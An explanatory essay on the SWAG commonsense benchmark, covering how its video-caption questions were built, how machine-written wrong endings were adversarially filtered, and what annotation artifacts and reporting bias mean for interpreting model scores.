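# The SWAG benchmark as a test of everyday knowledge in language models

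## What SWAG asks and why it was made

SWAG (Situations With Adversarial Generations) is a dataset of about 113,000 multiple-choice questions in English about what is likely to happen next in a described scene. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, introduced it as a test for computer programs that process language. They wanted questions that people find easy and that a program could not answer from the style of the wording alone. One of their examples begins "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She" and offers four ways to finish the second sentence:

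- (a) is in the crowd, watching the dancers.
- (b) sits on a bench as her sister plays with the doll.
- (c) nervously sets her fingers on the keys.
- (d) smiles with someone as the music plays.

The answer is (c), and most readers will have found it within seconds by relying on facts that the question leaves out. Someone who sits down at a piano on a stage is usually about to play it, pianists play with their fingers, and a performer does not normally sit in her own audience. The wrong answers are grammatical and more or less on topic, so looking for musical words is not enough to identify the right one.

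The first sentence and the word "She" form the context, and the four completions are the endings. The answer key marks one ending, the gold ending, as correct; the other three are distractors. When the dataset came out in August 2018, a majority vote of five crowd workers picked the gold ending on 88% of a sample of 100 questions, while the best program that Zellers and colleagues tried managed 59.2% on the test set. Two months later, a Google system named BERT did about as well as people, Cade Metz (2018) reported in the New York Times article *Finally, A Machine That Can Finish Your Sentence*. BERT may have picked up a good deal of knowledge about everyday scenes, a program may have been able to answer many of the questions without it, or both may be partly true.

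### How a program takes the test

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to words, given the words around them. It learns by predicting words in a large amount of text and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, whenever a prediction is off. Some models predict the next word, while BERT predicts words missing from anywhere in a sentence, such as the one missing from "bought a ____ of milk". To fill many such gaps well, a model has to learn a lot about which words go together, and possibly something about shops and milk.

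BERT is also a pretrained encoder, a network that has learned from large amounts of text to turn a passage into vectors, which are lists of numbers that can serve as input for other tasks. During pretraining, the long first stage, the network only fills gaps in text. During fine-tuning, a shorter second stage, researchers train it further on labelled examples of a particular task. SWAG supplies about 73,000 questions for this. The network scores each of the four endings, and the training procedure changes its parameters so that the gold ending tends to score highest. Researchers then measure performance on questions the network has not seen. A good result can come from what the network learned in pretraining, from regularities in the 73,000 training questions, or from both, and the score alone does not show which.

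That score is accuracy, the share of questions for which the program picks the gold ending. Blind guessing among four endings gives 25% on average, which is the chance level. Comparing scores across tests requires knowing each test's chance level. The best program in the original trial of the Story Cloze Test, an earlier benchmark with two endings per question, reached 58.5%, close to the 59.2% on SWAG. But guessing between two endings gives 50%, so the Story Cloze program beat chance by only 8.5 percentage points, while the SWAG program beat it by 34.2.

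### Everyday knowledge and why it is hard to test

Everyday knowledge, or common sense, is what nearly all adults know about how objects, people and events normally behave. In *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, Davis and Marcus (2015) gave deliberately silly examples: a pin stuck into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot and leaves the pin intact, and a polyester shirt is no use for making a salad. Ordinary reading depends on such facts, though nobody needs to think about them. If a sentence mentions a pin, a carrot and then "it had a hole", the reader knows at once that "it" is the carrot.

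People seldom write these facts down. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, looked up phrase counts from roughly a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared about 2.8 million times and "breathed" about 725,000 times, and "was late" outnumbered "was on time" by about fifteen to one. A program that used these counts to estimate how often things happen would rank murder as more common than breathing. Gordon and Van Durme call this mismatch between text and the world reporting bias. They explain it partly by the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which says that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and leave out what the listener can be expected to know.

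Some everyday knowledge still gets into text indirectly. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people normally have two legs, and someone who writes that a dropped glass didn't break implies that dropped glasses often do. How much of this knowledge a model can recover seems to depend on the model and the kind of fact. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked large language models such as GPT-3 and PaLM for the typical colours of objects. They concluded that very large models can overcome certain types of reporting bias that smaller models had amplified.

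Judging how likely an event is may be harder for a model than naming colours. According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), impossible events are nearly absent from training text, so models correctly give them low probability. Likely and unlikely events are harder to tell apart, because writers leave out likely events and discuss unlikely ones at length. If that is right, a SWAG question with three impossible endings is easier for a model than one whose wrong endings are only unlikely.

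People also leave things out of captions, which SWAG is built from. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, note that a person captioning a picture of a boy throwing a ball is unlikely to add that the ball will then fall. They estimated that about 0.2% of captions in LAION-2B, a very large collection of captioned web images, express a before-or-after relation. They found that larger models and training sets alone did not make up for the missing information. Their experiments used models that combine images with text, so the result applies to text-only models by analogy at best.

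Answers to an open question such as "What happens next?" would also be hard to mark, because countless replies would be acceptable and someone would have to judge each one. Davis and Marcus point out that commonsense reasoning nearly always yields conclusions that are plausible but not guaranteed. The woman at the piano, for example, might stand up again and walk off. Choi (2022), one of SWAG's creators, makes the same point in *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence*, noting that new information can overturn almost any guess about what comes next.

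One way around this is to have people rate how likely a statement is on a scale, as the earlier dataset JOCI did. Zellers and colleagues preferred a choice among fixed endings because, they argued, it leaves less room for ambiguous labels and lets people and machines take the same test. The ending marked correct then only has to be better than three alternatives. Choi later described a drawback of this format for benchmarks in general. People come up with the likely continuation directly, without listing and comparing less likely ones, whereas a program taking a multiple-choice test compares the options it is given. The program could answer correctly by ruling out three endings, even if it could never have proposed the fourth.

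### From entailment to a likely future

SWAG borrows its format from natural language inference, a long-established task in which a program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how they are related. There are usually three labels. The label is entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true, contradiction if it makes the hypothesis definitely false, and neutral otherwise. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from SNLI, a large dataset for this task. The premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. It entails the hypothesis that at least three people are on the dock. The hypothesis that she sells the sticks to support her family is neutral, because it could be true or false given the premise.

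The piano question has no right answer by this standard, because sitting down at a piano does not entail setting one's fingers on the keys. An SNLI annotator would have to label the gold ending neutral, along with many worse endings. Zellers and colleagues instead ask whether an ending describes a possible *future* world that a person could anticipate from the context, rather than whether two sentences describe the same possible worlds. They call the task grounded commonsense inference, "grounded" because the situations are physical ones that somebody filmed.

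They also tested whether skill at entailment carries over to SWAG. They took a version of ESIM, a strong inference model, that was trained on SNLI and used its probabilities for the three labels to choose among SWAG endings. It scored 36.1%, compared with the 59.2% mentioned above for the same design trained on SWAG. The gap supports their view that the two tasks require different reasoning, although part of it may come from the difference in source material, since SNLI is based on photo captions and SWAG on video captions.

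SWAG was not the first test to ask for the plausible answer. *SemEval 2012 Task 7* (2012), a shared competition for language-processing systems, stressed that both answers to its questions were conceivable and the premise entailed neither, yet readers had no trouble choosing. In 2018, however, there was still no test of this kind large enough to train on.

### Commonsense tests before SWAG

The questions in that competition came from the Choice of Plausible Alternatives, or COPA. Each gives a premise and two possible causes or effects. In one sample from Andrew Gordon's *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)*, someone tips a bottle, and the liquid inside either freezes or pours out. The set has 1,000 questions, half for development and half for testing, which is enough to compare systems but very few for training a neural network.

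Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues (2016), in *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories*, worked on a larger scale. They paid crowd workers to write the ROCStories corpus, nearly 50,000 five-sentence stories about daily life, and built the Story Cloze Test from it. A program reads four sentences of a story and chooses between a right and a wrong fifth. In one story, a couple who have been together for two years go to a carnival, and the man gets down on one knee at the Ferris wheel. He then either proposes or wipes mud off his boot. Zellers and colleagues put the number of these items at about 10,000, but Mostafazadeh and colleagues report collecting 13,500 and keeping 3,742 after checks. The training stories had only their true endings, so a model could not learn from them what a wrong ending looks like.

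The Story Cloze Test was carefully built. One person wrote both endings to each story, each ending had to make sense on its own, and three other workers judged every completed story. People scored 100% on the items that were kept, while nine programs scored close to chance. Mostafazadeh and colleagues thought it safe to say that a model with a high score would show "some level of deeper story understanding".

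Within about a year this turned out to be wrong. Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, trained a simple statistical classifier on the style of the endings alone: their length, short sequences of letters, and patterns of common words and parts of speech. It picked the right ending 72.4% of the time without seeing the four sentences of the story, so it cannot have relied on understanding the story. Wrong endings were slightly shorter, with fewer pronouns and more negative words such as "hates". Apparently people write a little differently when told to spoil a story. The comparison with the earlier programs is not entirely fair, because this classifier could learn from endings already labelled right and wrong. Roy Schwartz and Yejin Choi, who worked on that study, were among the four researchers who made SWAG the next year.

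### Clues in the wording

Gururangan and colleagues found the same problem in the large inference datasets and called it an annotation artifact. This is a pattern in how annotators word their answers that makes it possible to guess the label without the intended reasoning. They gave only the hypotheses from SNLI to fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as a bag of n-grams, which is a collection of single words and short word sequences that ignores where they appear in the text. It labelled 67.0% of the hypotheses correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label.

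The clues come from shortcuts that crowd workers take. Negating something is a quick way to contradict a premise, so words like "nobody" and "never" are a sign of contradiction. Workers can also write an entailed sentence quickly by making the premise vaguer, for example by changing "dog" to "animal". The instructions probably encouraged this. In their example, the premise was that two dogs were running through a field and the entailed sentence was that there were animals outdoors. "Animal" and "outdoors" became two of the words most typical of entailed hypotheses.

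Models given both sentences also benefited from clues in the hypothesis. One of the strongest at the time scored 86.5% on the full SNLI test set, but 72.7% on the items that fastText got wrong and 93.4% on the rest. The model was therefore using more than those clues, but its overall score overstated how much more. Other datasets had the same problem. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) covers ten datasets, and in six of them a model given only the hypothesis did clearly better than always guessing the most common label.

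Removing the easy items does not reliably fix the problem. Gururangan and colleagues observe that deleting every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word mostly under the other two labels, making it a clue that the label is not contradiction. Having a language model write the hypotheses does not fix the problem either. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses alone scored 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4 and 72% on SNLI's own.

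Zellers and colleagues therefore needed tens of thousands of questions. These were usually collected by paying people to write right and wrong answers, which was known to leave clues about which answer was right. They instead had a language model write the wrong endings and applied adversarial filtering, repeatedly training other models to spot the wrong endings and replacing the easily spotted ones with harder ones. If this worked, a program would have to know something about pianos and performers to do well.

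*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) notes that four widely used commonsense tests, including SWAG's successor HellaSwag, still rely on the assumption behind that "if", namely that a correct answer requires information the prompt does not state. A model may have that information and still not use it. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested twelve large language models on tasks with an unstated practical requirement, such as the need to bring the car to a car wash. Prominent but irrelevant details, especially numbers, often led the models to overlook the requirement. In many of the failures examined more closely, however, the same model could supply the missing fact once the researchers removed the original framing.

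A score on SWAG could therefore reflect knowledge of how scenes unfold, clues left in the endings, patterns learned from the training questions, or knowledge that a model applies in one setting but not in another. What does a high SWAG score show about a model's everyday knowledge?

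## How a video caption becomes a question

Every SWAG question began as two consecutive captions from the same video. Zellers and colleagues give the example of "The mixer creams the butter" followed by "Sugar is added to the mixing bowl". A constituency parser, a program that breaks sentences into nested phrases, split the second caption into the noun phrase "Sugar" and the verb phrase "is added to the mixing bowl". The first caption and "Sugar" became the context, and the verb phrase became the "found ending", meaning the ending found in the real caption. The researchers left out sentences that were very short, lacked a verb phrase or contained a word that rarely appears in the captions.

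A language model, called the generator, then wrote other endings to follow "Sugar", such as "is placed in the oven" and "is using a red sponge to add eggs and parsley". A finished question normally combines the ending found in the caption with three generated ones that passed filtering and a check by crowd workers.

Formally, the context is a pair c = (s, n), where s is the complete first sentence and n is the noun phrase that opens the second. The four endings are v₁ to v₄. A model computes a score f(s, n, v) for each ending, and its answer is the ending with the highest score:

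answer = argmaxᵢ f(s, n, vᵢ), for i = 1, 2, 3, 4

In the kitchen example, s is "The mixer creams the butter", n is "Sugar", and one of the four v's is "is added to the mixing bowl". A function called softmax turns the four scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. The model is right if the gold ending gets a higher probability than any other ending, even if that probability is only 30%.

### Web videos and movies

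The captions come from two collections that other researchers had made to teach computers to describe video. One of them, ActivityNet Captions, supplied 51,439 of the sentence pairs. It covers YouTube clips of 203 types of activity, such as doing gymnastics or playing the guitar. Krishna, Hata and colleagues explain in *Dense-Captioning Events in Videos* (2017) that crowd workers watched about 20,000 videos, averaging three minutes, and wrote a paragraph about each, with one sentence per event. The workers then marked when each event started and ended. A typical paragraph has three or four sentences, and a typical sentence covers 36 seconds.

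The workers who captioned the videos had to write coherent paragraphs, so they could use "he" or "she" for someone they had already introduced. SWAG keeps only two sentences at a time, so a question can begin with "He" without any indication of who he is.

The other 62,118 pairs come from the Large Scale Movie Description Challenge (LSMDC). Rohrbach, Torabi and colleagues (2016), in *Movie Description*, counted 118,114 sentences from 202 movies, while Zellers and colleagues put the collection at about 128,000 captions. Most of the text is audio description, narration that tells blind viewers what is on the screen, and the rest comes from film scripts. Rohrbach and colleagues found that audio descriptions report what a scene shows, whereas scripts, written before filming, report what should happen. They matched the script sentences to the film by hand and removed irrelevant ones, but kept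 sentences with minor mistakes. The movie captions use "someone" instead of characters' names, which accounts for some of the odd phrasing in SWAG.

Narrators of audio description speak only in the pauses between lines of dialogue, so a long conversation can separate two consecutive captions. Zellers and colleagues therefore dropped any pair of movie captions more than 25 seconds apart. They set no such limit for ActivityNet, whose videos already came in clips.

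Even with the limit, the next caption does not always describe a later event. In the audio description of *Les Misérables*, people rush out onto the street, and the next sentence says that a man is trapped under a cart. The cart had already fallen on him, but the narrator mentions it when the camera reaches it. Events in a web video can also happen at the same time, such as one person playing the piano while another dances. Krishna and colleagues found that 10% of their descriptions overlap in time. For pairs like these, the correct answer to a SWAG question is what the describer mentioned next, which is only roughly the same as what happened next.

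### How many questions there are

SWAG has 113,557 questions, divided into three parts. The *Dataset Card for Situations With Adversarial Generations*, on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face, gives the exact size of each part. These sizes and the counts from Zellers and colleagues together show where the gold endings in each part came from.

| Part | Questions | Found ending is gold | Generated ending is gold |
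|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 73,546 | 47,928 | 25,618 |
| Validation | 20,006 | 20,006 | 0 |
| Test | 20,005 | 20,005 | 0 |
| Total | 113,557 | 87,939 | 25,618 |

Researchers use the validation questions to compare versions of a model while developing it. The answers to the test questions are secret, so a team has to submit its model's choices to a leaderboard to get a test score. This makes it harder to tune a model to the test.

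The 25,618 questions with a generated gold ending are a by-product of the check by crowd workers. When a worker ranked a generated ending best and the found ending second, Zellers and colleagues took this as a sign that the generated ending was good. They then added an extra training question with that ending as the right answer. The extra question has the same context as the one with the found ending, which is the main reason SWAG has only 92,221 different contexts.

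The validation and test sets do not reuse contexts for questions with machine-written gold endings, to avoid bias from repeated contexts. In questions that count towards a score, the gold ending therefore always comes from a human-written caption and the distractors always come from a machine, so any difference in style that survived the filtering can help a model find the answer. In the training set, a machine wrote the gold ending in about 35% of questions.

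### What "grounded" means

Zellers and colleagues use "grounded" to mean only that the sentences describe filmed situations. The model itself gets only text, and a note in their diagram of the process reads "the videos are never used". The model therefore has no frame showing how big the pan is or whether the stove is on. Its information about pans has to come from its training text, which has the gaps that people leave when they write. The generated endings are not grounded even in filmed situations, because nobody filmed the events they describe.

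Other researchers use the word "grounding" differently. *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP* (Chandu, Bisk and Black, 2021) surveys its use in research on language processing, where it can refer to any link between text and data or between text and something else, such as images. In cognitive science, grounding is the process by which two people establish the shared information they need to communicate. SWAG involves no such exchange. In their list of example datasets, Chandu and colleagues put SWAG's task under text, not video. Bisk also worked on SWAG.

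Video captions have one advantage for this kind of test. Zellers and colleagues point out that the event in the found ending is known to be physically possible because it took place. That is a safe assumption for a YouTube clip of someone cooking, but less safe for movies, which make up more than half of the data. Movies can show impossible events, such as someone fighting off a giant in one SWAG question.

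### What happened and what was likely

A description can entail an event, make it likely, or merely leave it possible, and the event can also be what actually happened. In one published SWAG question, a man "pours the raw egg batter into the pan", and the next sentence starts with "He". The context entails that there is now egg in the pan. He will likely do something to cook the egg evenly, and he could drop the pan. In the gold ending, he lifts the pan and moves it around to shuffle the eggs, which is what actually happened according to the caption. This ending is also likely, but the context does not entail it, since he could have picked up a spatula or answered the phone.

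The distractors are wrong for different reasons. Stirring "the dough into a kite" is impossible, and swirling "the stir under the adhesive" makes no sense. Dropping "the tiny pan onto a plate" is possible but strange when cooking raw egg. ESIM+ELMo, the best program in the original study, nevertheless gave that ending a probability of 93% and the gold ending 5%.

In another question, an old man rides a small bumper car, and the next sentence begins with "Several people". The gold ending is that they get stuck with other bumper cars, which is common on a bumper-car ride, though the context doesn't guarantee it. It is also possible that the people "wait in the car" or run down a road. Zellers and colleagues argue that a reader can rule out the alternatives by knowing that bumper cars are tiny and do not work on roads or in parking lots. ESIM+ELMo gave 77% to "get in the parking lot" and 7%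 to the gold ending.

In *Ordinal Common-sense Inference*, the paper that introduced JOCI, Zhang, Duh and colleagues (2016) had proposed a finer, five-step scale: very likely, likely, plausible, technically possible and impossible. If Sam buys a new clock, it is very likely that the clock runs. If two friends are in a heated game of checkers, it is technically possible that someone shoots the checkers. If a person flips a coin, it is plausible that it came up heads, but nobody should conclude that it did. They also warned that judging how likely something is in the world differs from predicting what else a text will say.

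SWAG combines what actually came next with what would be a sensible guess. A found ending is the text that came next in the source, but it could become a gold ending only if a crowd worker ranked it first or second out of six. This check removed many found endings that were not sensible guesses. It was needed because workers labelled 19.0% of the found endings "unlikely", which the instructions defined as sounding ridiculous or impossible, even though they came from real captions.

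Some surprising events still got through. In the sample question on the Hugging Face page, a man rides a motorcycle down a hall and into an elevator. In the gold ending, he leaves the building, rides into a casino and performs tricks in front of an audience. Few people would predict the casino, but in the distractors he looks "at a mirror in the mirror", listens to a cup of coffee, or hands a bag from his pocket to somebody's grandmother. A person can answer correctly by noticing that only one ending relates to a motorcycle.

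The opposite problem is a distractor that is as good as the real ending. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) had the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash review the 3,243 questions in HellaSwag's validation set that reuse ActivityNet captions. It judged that 11.7% had more than one correct option and that the answer key was wrong in 1.7%. On a smaller sample, its judgments agreed with those of human reviewers about as well as the reviewers agreed with each other. The rates for SWAG may be higher or lower, because a different generator wrote HellaSwag's distractors. In both benchmarks, though, the problem arises because a video shows only one continuation when several would often have been reasonable.

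### What a model would need to know

SWAG mostly covers what people do with their bodies and the objects around them, and the order in which they do it. SNLI has many static verbs, such as "sit" and "wear", while SWAG has more verbs of action, such as "pull" and "hit", and more that mark a stage in an event, such as "start" and "come". Zellers and colleagues also ran a topic model, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together. One group contains "ball", "game" and "team", another "drink", "bowl" and "ingredient", and another "boat", "river" and "dive". A group with "eye", "smile", "lean" and "lip" probably comes largely from the movies. No listed group is about money, illness or the law, although adults have plenty of everyday knowledge about these too.

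Zellers and colleagues tested whether an existing database of everyday knowledge would be enough to answer the questions. They used ConceptNet, a large database that stores simple facts as relations between words, such as what a thing is used for. For each ending, their rule-based system found the main verb and its object, then counted the causal relations in ConceptNet between synonyms of the two. It chose the ending with the most relations and scored 26.0%, one point above chance.

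Patchy coverage is part of the explanation, since only 30.4% of the questions had an ending with even one such relation. ConceptNet, for example, lists bumper cars only as a type of vehicle. But even on the questions with relations to count, the system got only about 28% right, assuming it was at chance on the other 69.6%. The method also doesn't use the first sentence, so it can detect that people lift pans, but not whether lifting the pan makes sense after pouring in the egg.

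The entailment model that scored 36.1% received the whole context, but it output only the probabilities of the three SNLI labels for each ending. A simple model combined these into a score, with a weight of 0.59 for entailment, 0.46 for neutral and −0.42 for contradiction. If the weights apply directly to the probabilities, moving ten percentage points from contradiction to neutral raises the score by 0.088, while moving ten from neutral to entailment raises it by only 0.013. The score therefore mainly penalized contradictions. This helps rule out an ending that contradicts the context, but it doesn't help choose between lifting the pan and dropping it onto a plate, which are both neutral. A second entailment model with the same three labels scored 35.8%.

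### Where the best program went wrong

Zellers and colleagues trained ESIM+ELMo on SWAG itself. It combines ESIM with ELMo, a pretrained model that represents each word by a vector that depends on the words around it. To study the combined model's errors, they randomly selected 100 validation questions that it had answered wrongly. Five crowd workers compared the gold ending with the one the model had chosen, picked the better one and selected one or more reasons from a list. The workers preferred the gold ending 94% of the time.

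| Reason | What it means | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Situational | The gold ending fits the context better | 53.7% |
| Weirdness | The wrong ending is malformed in grammar or meaning | 18.1% |
| Plausibility | The wrong ending is implausible in any context | 14.4% |
| Ambiguous | Both endings seem equally likely | 12.0% |
| Novelty | The wrong ending only repeats what the context implies | 1.8% |

Workers could select several reasons, but the shares add up to 100%, so they are presumably shares of all the reasons given rather than of the questions.

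Zellers and colleagues concluded that the program was already good at filtering out weird and implausible endings, and that its main weakness was in understanding physical situations. The large share of situational reasons fits the claim about its weakness. The claim about filtering is harder to establish from a sample of mistakes, because the sample leaves out the weird endings that the program correctly rejected. Weirdness and plausibility together still make up 32.5% of the reasons, and in those cases the program chose an ending that people could see was wrong without the context.

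## How the wrong endings were written, filtered and checked

Every distractor in SWAG, including the malformed ones that ESIM+ELMo sometimes preferred, passed through three stages. A language model wrote 1,023 candidate endings for each context. Filter models cut these down to nine that were hard to tell from the found ending, and a crowd worker then compared five of the nine with the found ending. For the 92,221 contexts in the finished dataset, the language model wrote about 94 million candidates. The dataset contains 452,683 different endings, including the found ones, so fewer than one candidate in 200 was kept.

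### Writing the candidates

The generator is an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary of it as a vector. It uses this summary to compute the probability of each possible next word. Zellers and colleagues first trained it on pairs of sentences from BookCorpus, a large collection of books. They then trained it on pairs of captions from ActivityNet and the movie collection, so that its endings would resemble captions.

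They compared versions of the generator by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gives the n words of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gives two words probabilities of 1/4 and 1/16, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 8, as if the model had been choosing among eight equally likely words each time. The generator's perplexity on captions outside its training data was 31.2. The researchers also trained a network that reads backwards, which gave them another way to score candidates. They tried more complicated designs, but these overfitted, matching the training captions too closely to do any better on new ones.

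A language model may reproduce captions it was trained on, so a generator trained on all of them could have written "is added to the mixing bowl" as a candidate, putting the right answer among the wrong ones. Zellers and colleagues therefore divided the data into five parts, called folds, and trained five generators. Each one learned from four folds and wrote endings for the contexts in the fifth, so it had never seen the found endings for those contexts. This probably helped with the filtering too, because a generator gives unusually high probabilities to text it has memorized, and a filter model could have recognized the found endings from those probabilities alone.

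Beam search is a common way to turn a generator's probabilities into sentences. It extends each partial sentence by a word, keeps a fixed number of the most probable results, and repeats until the sentences are complete. Zellers and colleagues avoided it because its endings have a lower perplexity than real captions, which makes them easy to spot.

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, later measured how large this effect can be. They had GPT-2 Large, a newer language model trained on web pages, continue the openings of web documents, and compared the results with human-written text. The human text had a perplexity of 12.38, while text generated with beam search scored 1.48 and often got stuck repeating itself. The researchers suspect human text is less predictable because people avoid stating the obvious, which is also how Gordon and Van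 Durme explain reporting bias.

Zellers and colleagues write that they "greedily sample" the endings. The phrase is confusing because strictly greedy decoding always takes the most probable next word, so it would have produced one ending per context, not 1,023. In the GPT-2 experiment, greedy decoding had a perplexity of 1.50, close to beam search's. The phrase probably means that the generator drew each word at random according to its probabilities, without looking ahead. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) describes generating text this way for SWAG's successor, because beam search would have favoured common words.

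Random drawing instead produces text that is less predictable than human writing. In the GPT-2 experiment it gave a perplexity of 22.73, well above that of human text, because the model occasionally drew a very unlikely word and then had to continue from it. A similar draw may explain why SWAG's generator wrote about stirring "the dough into a kite". But 1,023 random endings vary a great deal, and some will be about as predictable as a real caption. Zellers and colleagues found that the endings tended to use words that suited the topic but often made little physical sense. They wanted endings like this, which a person could rule out but a program that only matched topics could not.

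The SWAG team first tried choosing wrong endings with simple rules based on perplexity, as earlier researchers had done for sentence-completion tests. Programs could still exploit cues in these endings, so the team switched to filter models that would look for such cues on their own.

### What makes a dataset adversarial

Zellers and colleagues call a dataset adversarial for a model if training on most of the dataset does not help the model with the rest. Their formal definition starts from a dataset D of N examples, each with an input xᵢ and a correct label yᵢ. The model f has adjustable parameters θ, and a loss function L measures how wrong its predictions are. Someone removes one example, trains the model on all the others and measures the loss on the removed one. Doing this for every example and averaging gives

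I(D, f) = (1/N) Σᵢ L(f with parameters θᵢ*, example i)

where θᵢ* stands for the parameters that minimize the loss on every example except i. The dataset is adversarial for f if I is high.

Suppose that found endings were usually shorter than generated ones. A model trained on all but one example would learn this pattern and usually classify the remaining one correctly, so the value of I would be low. A high value means that f could not find any pattern in the other examples that also applied to the one left out.

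The definition depends on the choice of f, so a dataset can be adversarial for a program that counts words and easy for BERT. It also does not involve human judgment. If somebody chose the right answers at random, no model could beat chance and the value of I would be high for every f, but the questions would be worthless. Making a dataset adversarial can therefore remove cues, but it cannot ensure that the answer key is correct.

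The aim for SWAG was to choose nine of the 1,023 candidates for each context so that I was as high as possible. There are about 3 × 10²¹ ways to choose nine for a single context, and the contexts can't be handled separately, because the distractors for one affect what the model learns and therefore its errors on all the others. Training methods for neural networks calculate how a slight change in each parameter would affect the loss, but this can't be done for the choice of endings, because each ending is either in the set or out of it. Even for one set of choices, computing I exactly would mean training a separate model for every example left out.

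The same difficulty arises in a related method that removes whole questions from a dataset. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) show in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* that finding the ideal subset would mean searching through a number of subsets that grows exponentially with the dataset's size. Like the SWAG team, they settled for an approximation that makes many small improvements.

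### One round of filtering

At any time during the filtering, each context has nine distractors assigned to it, and the other 1,014 candidates wait in reserve. A round goes as follows:

1. Split the contexts at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Train the filter model on the training part to tell found endings from the assigned distractors.
3. For each context in the test part, look for easy distractors, meaning those that the model scores below the found ending.
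4. Replace two of the easy distractors with candidates from the reserve that score higher than the ones they replace.

The next round starts with a new random split and a newly trained model, and the process continues until the model's accuracy stops falling.

This example uses the context "The mixer creams the butter. Sugar". The endings below come from Zellers and colleagues, but the scores and what happens in the round are invented for illustration.

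| Ending | Invented score | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| is added to the mixing bowl (found ending) | 1.2 | Stays, as the score to compare with |
| is putting vegetable fruits | −2.1 | Easy; leaves the set |
| is using a red sponge to add eggs and parsley | −1.4 | Easy; leaves the set |
| Five other assigned distractors | −0.3 to 0.9 | Easy; stay for now |
| Two other assigned distractors | 1.5 and 1.8 | Hard; stay |
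| is placed in the oven (reserve) | 1.6 | Replaces the vegetable fruits |
| is put on top of the vegetables (reserve) | 0.8 | Replaces the red sponge |

After the round, six of the nine distractors score below the found ending, down from seven. The ending about putting sugar on top of the vegetables is still easy, because the algorithm only requires a replacement to score higher than the distractor it replaces. That ending may be replaced in a later round. The ending about the oven now scores higher than the found ending, so this version of the filter model would choose wrongly between the two.

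Only contexts in the test part get new distractors. The filter model was trained on the answers for the training part and may have memorized them, so its scores there would not reliably show which distractors are easy in general. Each round uses a new split so that every context is eventually in the test part. Over the roughly 140 rounds that Zellers and colleagues plot, an average context would have been in the test part 28 times and had at most 56 replacements.

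Training a new model each time matters because the cues change. If the model has learned that distractors contain too many rare words, the replacements will tend to have fewer. After enough replacements, the distractors might even have fewer rare words than the found endings, which would also be a cue. Deleting SNLI contradictions that contain "no" causes the same problem. A newly trained model can learn the reversed cue, and the next replacements then counteract it. Le Bras and colleagues tested whether repeated filtering helps, using their own method on SNLI. RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, scored 72.1% on the items left after they used one model to remove the most predictable ones in a single pass. It scored 62.6% on a set of the same size left after repeated filtering with many models.

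### The four filter models

Zellers and colleagues wanted the filter to detect style, which they assumed should not help predict what happens next in a video. They used four small models that were sensitive to different aspects of style.

| Filter model | What it receives | Cues it can pick up |
|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | Perplexities, and the lengths of the context and ending | Wording that is too predictable or too odd; unusual length |
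| Bag of words | The average of the word vectors in the second sentence | Words that are typical of found or generated endings |
| Convolutional network | The second sentence, in stretches of two to five words | Short phrases that give an ending away |
| Bidirectional LSTM | The 100 most common words in order, and parts of speech in place of the others | Typical sentence patterns, whatever the topic |

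The multilayer perceptron is a simple network that takes a fixed list of numbers. Four are perplexities, computed with the forward and backward language models, of the context alone, the ending alone, the ending given the context, and the context given the ending. Another is the probability of the last word. A low probability can be a sign that the ending is incomplete, because the generator stopped after 25 words or punctuation marks even in the middle of a sentence.

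The bidirectional LSTM read each sentence in both directions. It received "noun" or "verb" in place of most words, so it could not distinguish a sentence about butter from one about bumper cars, but it could learn that generated sentences combined nouns and verbs slightly differently from real ones. Another small network combined the outputs of all four models, and the researchers trained the whole ensemble together in each round.

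They ran only the multilayer perceptron for the first 100 rounds, to save time. Le Bras and colleagues see having to retrain a model in every round as one of three drawbacks of this kind of filtering, and it would be a much bigger drawback with a large model such as BERT. The perceptron's accuracy fell, but the ensemble could still pick out many of the found endings, so removing one kind of cue had left other kinds in place, at least for these models. The ensemble's accuracy dropped substantially only when the other three models joined the filtering, from about 60% at the start to close to chance at the end.

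Individual words became poor clues to whether an ending was correct. The most predictive words Zellers and colleagues found in the finished dataset were rare. Endings containing "dotted" were correct 77% of the time and endings containing "similar" were wrong 81% of the time, after a correction for there being three wrong endings for each correct one. These figures rest on adjusted counts of only about 10 and 16, in a dataset with hundreds of thousands of endings.

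### How strong a filter should be

Zellers and colleagues acknowledged that subtle artifacts probably remained, because their filter models were "purely stylistic" and focused on the second sentence. The multilayer perceptron was a partial exception to that focus. It was not given the words of the context, but it was given perplexities that indicated how well the context and the ending predicted each other. Filtering should therefore have favoured distractors that, by the generator's measure, fit their context about as well as the found ending did. This is a low standard, because the same generator had written the nonsensical endings.

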